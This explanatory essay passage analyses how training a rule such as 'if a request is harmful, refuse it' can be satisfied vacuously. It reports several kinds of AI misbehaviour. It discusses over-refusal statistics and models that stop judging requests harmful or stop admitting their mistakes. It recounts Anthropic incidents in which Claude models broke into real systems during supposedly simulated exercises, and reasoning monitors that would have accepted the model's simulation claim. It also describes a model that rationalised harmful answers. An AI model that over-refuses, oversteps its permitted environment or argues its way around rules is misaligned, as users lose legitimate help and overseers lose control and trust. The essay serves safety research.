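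Neither method is a differentiable penalty in the sense used so far. The model's text consists of separate tokens, so the training program does not calculate how the score would change if the text changed slightly. In the basic form of the method, it estimates the gradient of the average reward R as the average of

R × ∂ log p(text) / ∂θ,

where p(text) is the probability that the model writes that text. The reward is just a number that makes the text more or less likely. Gradient descent does set other quantities, such as the parameters of the cost model and the multiplier. But the derivatives of "and" and "if-then" play no part in training the language model, so the problems with t-norms and fuzzy implications do not arise. A badly designed reward can still favour the wrong behaviour, as it did for the merchant. The meaning of a word like "harmful" now depends on the grader or the cost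 model, which can misjudge it.

### Refusing everything

"If a request is harmful, refuse it" is probably the most familiar rule of conduct for a chatbot. The user writes the request, so the chatbot can't satisfy the rule vacuously by making the antecedent false, the way the digit classifiers did. But it can easily satisfy the rule by refusing every request, which makes the consequent always true. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

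Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let r be the probability that the model refuses. The product penalty is h(1 − r). For harmless requests it is zero whatever the model does, so only the reward for helpfulness discourages needless refusals. This would not matter if the model could perfectly distinguish the two. Suppose instead that it cannot tell the requests in some group apart, and that a share q of them is harmful. If answering a harmful request costs λ and refusing a harmless one costs 1, the average cost is

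λq(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

The best policy is to refuse the whole group if q, the fraction of requests that are harmful, exceeds 1/(1 + λ), and to answer all of it otherwise. With λ = 9, the model should refuse once more than 10% of the requests are harmful, so almost nine in ten of its refusals could be unnecessary. With λ = 99, the threshold is 1%. Increasing the penalty therefore produces more over-refusal, unless the model also learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

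The merchant that circled near its home behaved similarly, since an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Rule Based Rewards address this by specifying the desired type of response to each kind of request. The model should comply with harmless requests, so a needless refusal directly lowers the reward.

To detect over-refusal, testers need harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), along with similar requests that are unsafe. A model that refuses everything handles every unsafe request correctly but fails on all the safe ones.

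## What would these failures do to a rule about an AI system's conduct?

A chatbot can satisfy the rule "if a request is harmful, refuse it" vacuously, by judging requests harmless. This can happen when the model that answers also supplies the judgement of harm, h, because training can then change h. The rule about upside-down sixes has the same weakness. Most of what follows is inference from small experiments and simple arithmetic, since nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a chatbot on this penalty and lets training change h.

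### A model that judges harm for itself

Suppose an engineer asks the model whether each request is harmful and uses the probability of "yes" as h. As before, r is the probability that the model refuses, and the product penalty is h(1 − r). For one request that really is harmful, the model starts at h = 0.6 and r = 0.2. It rates the request as probably harmful but usually answers it anyway, so the penalty is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48.

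The two values add up to less than 1, so gradient descent satisfies the rule by making its "if" part false. If h and r can move freely, h² − (1 − r)² stays at −0.28, and the penalty reaches zero at h = 0 and r = 1 − √0.28 = 0.47. The model has stopped calling the request harmful but still answers it about half the time. An engineer who watches only the penalty would see the rule go from badly broken to perfectly satisfied.

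In a real network, h and r are each computed from a score, so r keeps rising slowly. But when h has fallen to 0.1, r is only 0.45, and the penalty pulls on the refusal score with about a quarter of its original strength, so a modest pull in the other direction is enough to stop r from rising further.

A helpfulness objective supplies that pull. Suppose each refusal costs 0.3:

loss = h(1 − r) + 0.3r.

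The gradient now raises r only while h is above 0.3, but it lowers h at every value. From the same starting point, r climbs to 0.26, is back at 0.2 when h reaches 0, and then falls to 0. With the penalty alone, the vacuous solution and the intended one both have zero loss. The helpfulness term raises the loss of the intended solution (h = 1, r = 1) to 0.3 and leaves that of the vacuous one (h = 0, r = 0) at zero, so a better optimiser would only find the wrong solution more reliably. For training to end in a refusal, the starting values of h and r must now add up to more than 1.3 instead of 1.

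The result changes if something other than the rule determines h. The next table shows the results of the same request in four set-ups, all with the same starting point.

| What determines h | Cost of a refusal | h at the end | r at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The model | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A separately trained classifier, which stays fixed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| The model, with the label "harmful" for this request | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

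In the last row, the label adds −log h to the loss. This pushes h up with strength 1/h, which is at least 1, while the penalty pushes it down with strength 1 − r, which is at most 1. Training therefore raises h from any starting point, unless the engineer gives the rule a much larger weight.

With a fixed classifier, the model learns to repeat the classifier's mistakes, answering every harmful request rated below 0.3 and refusing every harmless one rated above 0.3. Fixing the classifier is safer than only blocking the gradient to h, because other training can change h as a side effect if the model still supplies it.

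Freezing the classifier's parameters is not enough if the classifier reads what the model writes. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during what should have been simulated security exercises. It then tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would have missed the most serious incident because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was a simulation.

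### Two kinds of harm and one refusal

A developer may want the model to distinguish between different kinds of harmful request. Suppose the model reports two concepts, "weapons" and "self-harm", and must refuse if either is present. A model that reports "weapons" for both kinds of request still refuses exactly when it should. This rule has the same structure as the pedestrian and red light example, so 26 wrong maps fit it.

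This confusion causes no problems until a second rule treats the two harms differently. For example, the developer may require replies to anyone at risk of self-harm to include a crisis line number. If the training data also contain correct replies for this rule, only three of the 26 wrong maps remain possible, just as with the emergency rule for the ambulance. If the developer instead adds the rule after training, as a line of code that acts on the model's concepts, someone at risk of self-harm gets a refusal without the number, even though the system has obeyed both rules according to its own concepts.

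Language models learn wrong cues for when to refuse. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a program that composes prompts from features such as "contains technical content", keeps the features that produce failures, and recombines them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for a PHP function, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. Four of the six commercial models they tested refused all 75 prompts that the search returned without justification, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 1%. These figures come from a search for failures, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use, and newer models have replaced all six. But rewording the prompts lowered the failure rates only slightly, so the models had probably learned a general cue.

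Murray and colleagues attribute this to how developers assemble training data. Each dataset shows that a behaviour should occur, but rarely shows where it should stop. In the terms used here, the data specify the "then" part of the rule but leave the "if" part ambiguous.

### Exceptions make a rule quieter

A carefully written rule of conduct has exceptions, and each exception adds a condition to the "if" part. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse to help someone get into an account if the account belongs to another person, the owner has not agreed, no court has ordered it, nobody is in danger, and the method gets around a password. Suppose the model gives each of these five conditions a value of 0.8 and refuses with a probability of 0.2.

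With the Łukasiewicz "and", the rule then has no effect on training, as in the earlier example with ten conditions. With the product, most of the gradient goes to the conditions rather than to the refusal. An exception that makes the rule fairer therefore also weakens the training signal and makes the rule easier to satisfy vacuously.

### How far does the inference carry?

These failures can also occur in large AI systems. The penalty h(1 − r) is zero whenever h = 0, so the vacuous solution exists for a network of any size that can output a low h. Shortcuts can also exist at any size. Marconato and colleagues trace them to four factors: the rules, the coverage of the training data, the functions that the network can learn, and the loss. A larger network directly changes only the functions it can learn, and it can usually learn more wrong maps as well as more right ones. The Llama 2 model,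 which is far larger than the digit classifiers, reached the trivial solution of answering "yes" to everything.

However, training won't necessarily find a bad solution just because one exists. That depends on where training starts and on what else constrains h, and a language model differs from the digit classifiers in both respects. Those classifiers had never learned what a six was, whereas a pretrained model already has something like a concept of harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal inside language models. A direction is a pattern of activity that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's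 judgement of harm.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on this internal judgement, which is the equivalent of h. This is probably the best evidence against the harmful-request example, because the training pushed the models to answer without changing the judgement much.

A failure that already exists in language models also seems to lie mostly in the "then" part. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, like English and German, but only 43.9% in rarer ones, like Yoruba and Khmer. Yet a harmfulness direction found in the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rarer ones. In most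 languages, a random harmful request scored higher on this direction than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. Harmful requests did score lower in the rarer languages, so the "if" part had weakened too.

The weakness in this objection is that the h in the penalty may not be the model's internal judgement. In the example, h was the model's answer to a question, and training can change what a model reports about a request while leaving its internal representation mostly unchanged.

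An experiment by Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, suggests that this can happen. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a short constitution with five rules, including one to avoid harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Afterwards, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers about as often as the original model did after the same rewards. But 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. This reasoning treated instructions for a shiv as acceptable because it is "just a small weapon", and described using stolen credit cards as a "non-lethal crime".

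The reward had fixed the "then" part of the rule as false, so the rule could hold only if the "if" part was false too. The models' reasoning treated it as false. The experiment still differs from the penalty in important ways. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the forbidden behaviour openly, on half of the training batch, and used one model of one size. They also did not examine the models' internal representations, so we don't know whether the models' judgement changed or only the argument they gave.

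Something similar happened in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, although no such reward was involved. Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers in an exercise whose instructions said it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet, and it uploaded malicious software to a public repository. When Anthropic later showed separate instances of the same model the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the condition, but did not do so when that would have meant giving up the task.

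Anthropic also reran the model from the point just before it committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model then wrote in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, that the target might be real, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in roughly 45% of runs, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload. So the model could judge the "if" part of a rule correctly and still take the wrong action. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, so the incident is not evidence that a penalty or reward produced the bias.

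The other objection, that hardly anyone trains conduct with t-norms, is correct and considerably limits the inference. The values 0.47 and 1.3 apply only to the product penalty, and the rule with five conditions had no effect only under one definition of "and". The truth table does carry over. If a grader checks only whether a model's conduct fits the rule, and accepts the model's own account of the facts, it will give full marks whenever the model reports that the "if" part is false. The experiment with the small weapon used no fuzzy logic, and the "if" part still became false.

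### A duty is not an if-then statement

The formula itself is part of the problem. "If a request is harmful, refuse it" is logically equivalent to "if the model does not refuse, the request is not harmful". This reversal is sensible for ravens, since an object that isn't black probably isn't a raven, but it is absurd for a duty, because answering a request cannot make it harmless. The penalty applies the same reversal when it pulls h down. The strength of that pull is 1 − r, so the more readily the model answers a request, the harder the penalty pushes it to classify the request as harmless.

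Philosophers who study deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, know a related difficulty. They call a duty that applies only after a violation, like the merchant's duty to hand over its goods, a contrary-to-duty obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are hard to express with the ordinary "if-then". In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you have promised to help a friend on Friday:

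1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep your promise, you do not apologise.
3. If you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You do not keep your promise.

All four can be true together. If k stands for "you keep your promise", a for "you apologise" and O for "it ought to be that", the sentences translate into standard deontic logic as O(k), O(if k then not a), if not k then O(a), and not k. The first two imply O(not a) and the last two imply O(a), but the system does not allow contradictory obligations.

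We can remove the contradiction by moving the O, but the sentence we change then follows from one of the others. If the third sentence becomes O(if not k then a), it follows from the first, because you keep your promise wherever everything is as it ought to be, so the "if" part is false there. The same reasoning would show that if you break your promise, you ought to slash your friend's tyres. If we instead change the second sentence to "if k then O(not a)", it follows from the fourth, again because the "if" part is false. In both cases the duty is vacuously true, so vacuous satisfaction can occur without a neural network.

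A chatbot also needs duties that apply after it has made a mistake. For example, if it has given dangerous advice, it should say so and correct it. Let b be the probability the model assigns to having made such a mistake, and d the probability that it reports the mistake. The penalty is b(1 − d). As long as the model behaves well in training, b is close to zero and d receives almost no gradient, so the model does not learn the duty. When it does make a mistake, it can lower the penalty either by reporting the mistake, which raises d, or by no longer admitting that it made one, which lowers b. The second response violates the duty, because the duty is to admit mistakes.

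Many deontic logicians write a conditional duty with a special operator, O(B/A). In the system of Carmo and Jones, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, it means that B is obligatory in any context in which A is a fixed fact, provided that B is possible. The agent therefore cannot comply by changing A. The closest equivalent in training is the fixed classifier, where h is given and only r can change. An engineer can borrow the idea of a fixed condition even though philosophers still disagree about which logic of duty is correct and this system has its own problems.

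### Writing and testing such a rule

Something other than the rule should therefore determine whether the "if" part holds, either labels or a classifier that does not read the model's own arguments. Few labels may be needed. When Aziz and colleagues reused the harmfulness direction from common languages in rarer ones, one or two labelled requests of each kind often improved the classifier. The difference between 79% and 1% in Anthropic's test also supports having a separate instance judge the evidence without the history of the task.

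A developer should also report how often the model recognises harmful requests and how often it refuses them, as two separate figures. The model that ended at h = 0 and r = 0.47 in Li and colleagues' digit experiment would have a perfect score for compliance with the rule, despite scoring 0% for recognition and 47% for refusal. Neither of the last two figures can replace the other, because recognition can rise without changing behaviour. In the rerun, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged far more often that its target might be real, but it acted no differently.

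Compliance rates are meaningful only for cases in which the rule's condition holds. If one test request in a hundred is harmful, a model that answers everything still obeys the rule "refuse harmful requests" in 99% of cases. To test contrary-to-duty rules, which apply only after another rule has been broken, testers have to create the violation themselves, for instance by starting the model halfway through a dangerous answer and checking whether it stops and corrects itself. Situations that developers don't think of are harder to cover. For example, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

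Finally, rules that share a concept should require different responses to it. Adding the rule about the crisis line removed 23 of the 26 wrong maps, whereas another rule demanding refusal for both harms would have removed none. The failures Murray and colleagues found suggest doing the same with examples. A harmless request about invoices and a fraudulent one share vocabulary, so a model that must answer the first and refuse the second cannot rely on the words alone.

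### Why keep soft penalties?

Replacing soft penalties with a hard constraint, such as a layer that forces a refusal whenever h is high, would still leave the system dependent on a learned judgement of harm. Harm is also a matter of degree. A weighted penalty can balance a small risk against a large benefit, while a hard rule needs a threshold. Switching to reinforcement learning with a judge would not help either, since Khursheed and colleagues used that method and their models still argued that the condition did not apply. A penalty at least has separate terms for the two halves of the rule, which an engineer can measure and correct.

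A soft penalty can also work well once both halves have labels. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured how closely a model's internal state points along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction. Call these two values p and q. On prompts with the label "harmful", one part of their loss is

max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q),

where m is a margin that both values should reach. On harmless prompts it is max(0, p) + max(0, q), so neither value should be above zero. If m were 0.5 and a harmful prompt had p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the loss would be 0.3, and all of the gradient would go to the refusal. If p then fell below the margin, the loss would rise. The vacuous solution therefore has a cost, which it does not have under h(1 − r).

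With this method, the average success rate of four jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models also refused fewer harmless prompts than the original models did. Chua and colleagues also trained the models directly on refusal texts and penalised changes to their answers on harmless prompts, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the margin terms. For each labelled prompt, their loss requires the model both to recognise what kind of request it is and to respond accordingly. This is no longer a translation of "if harmful, then refuse", but it is closer to what the rule's author meant.
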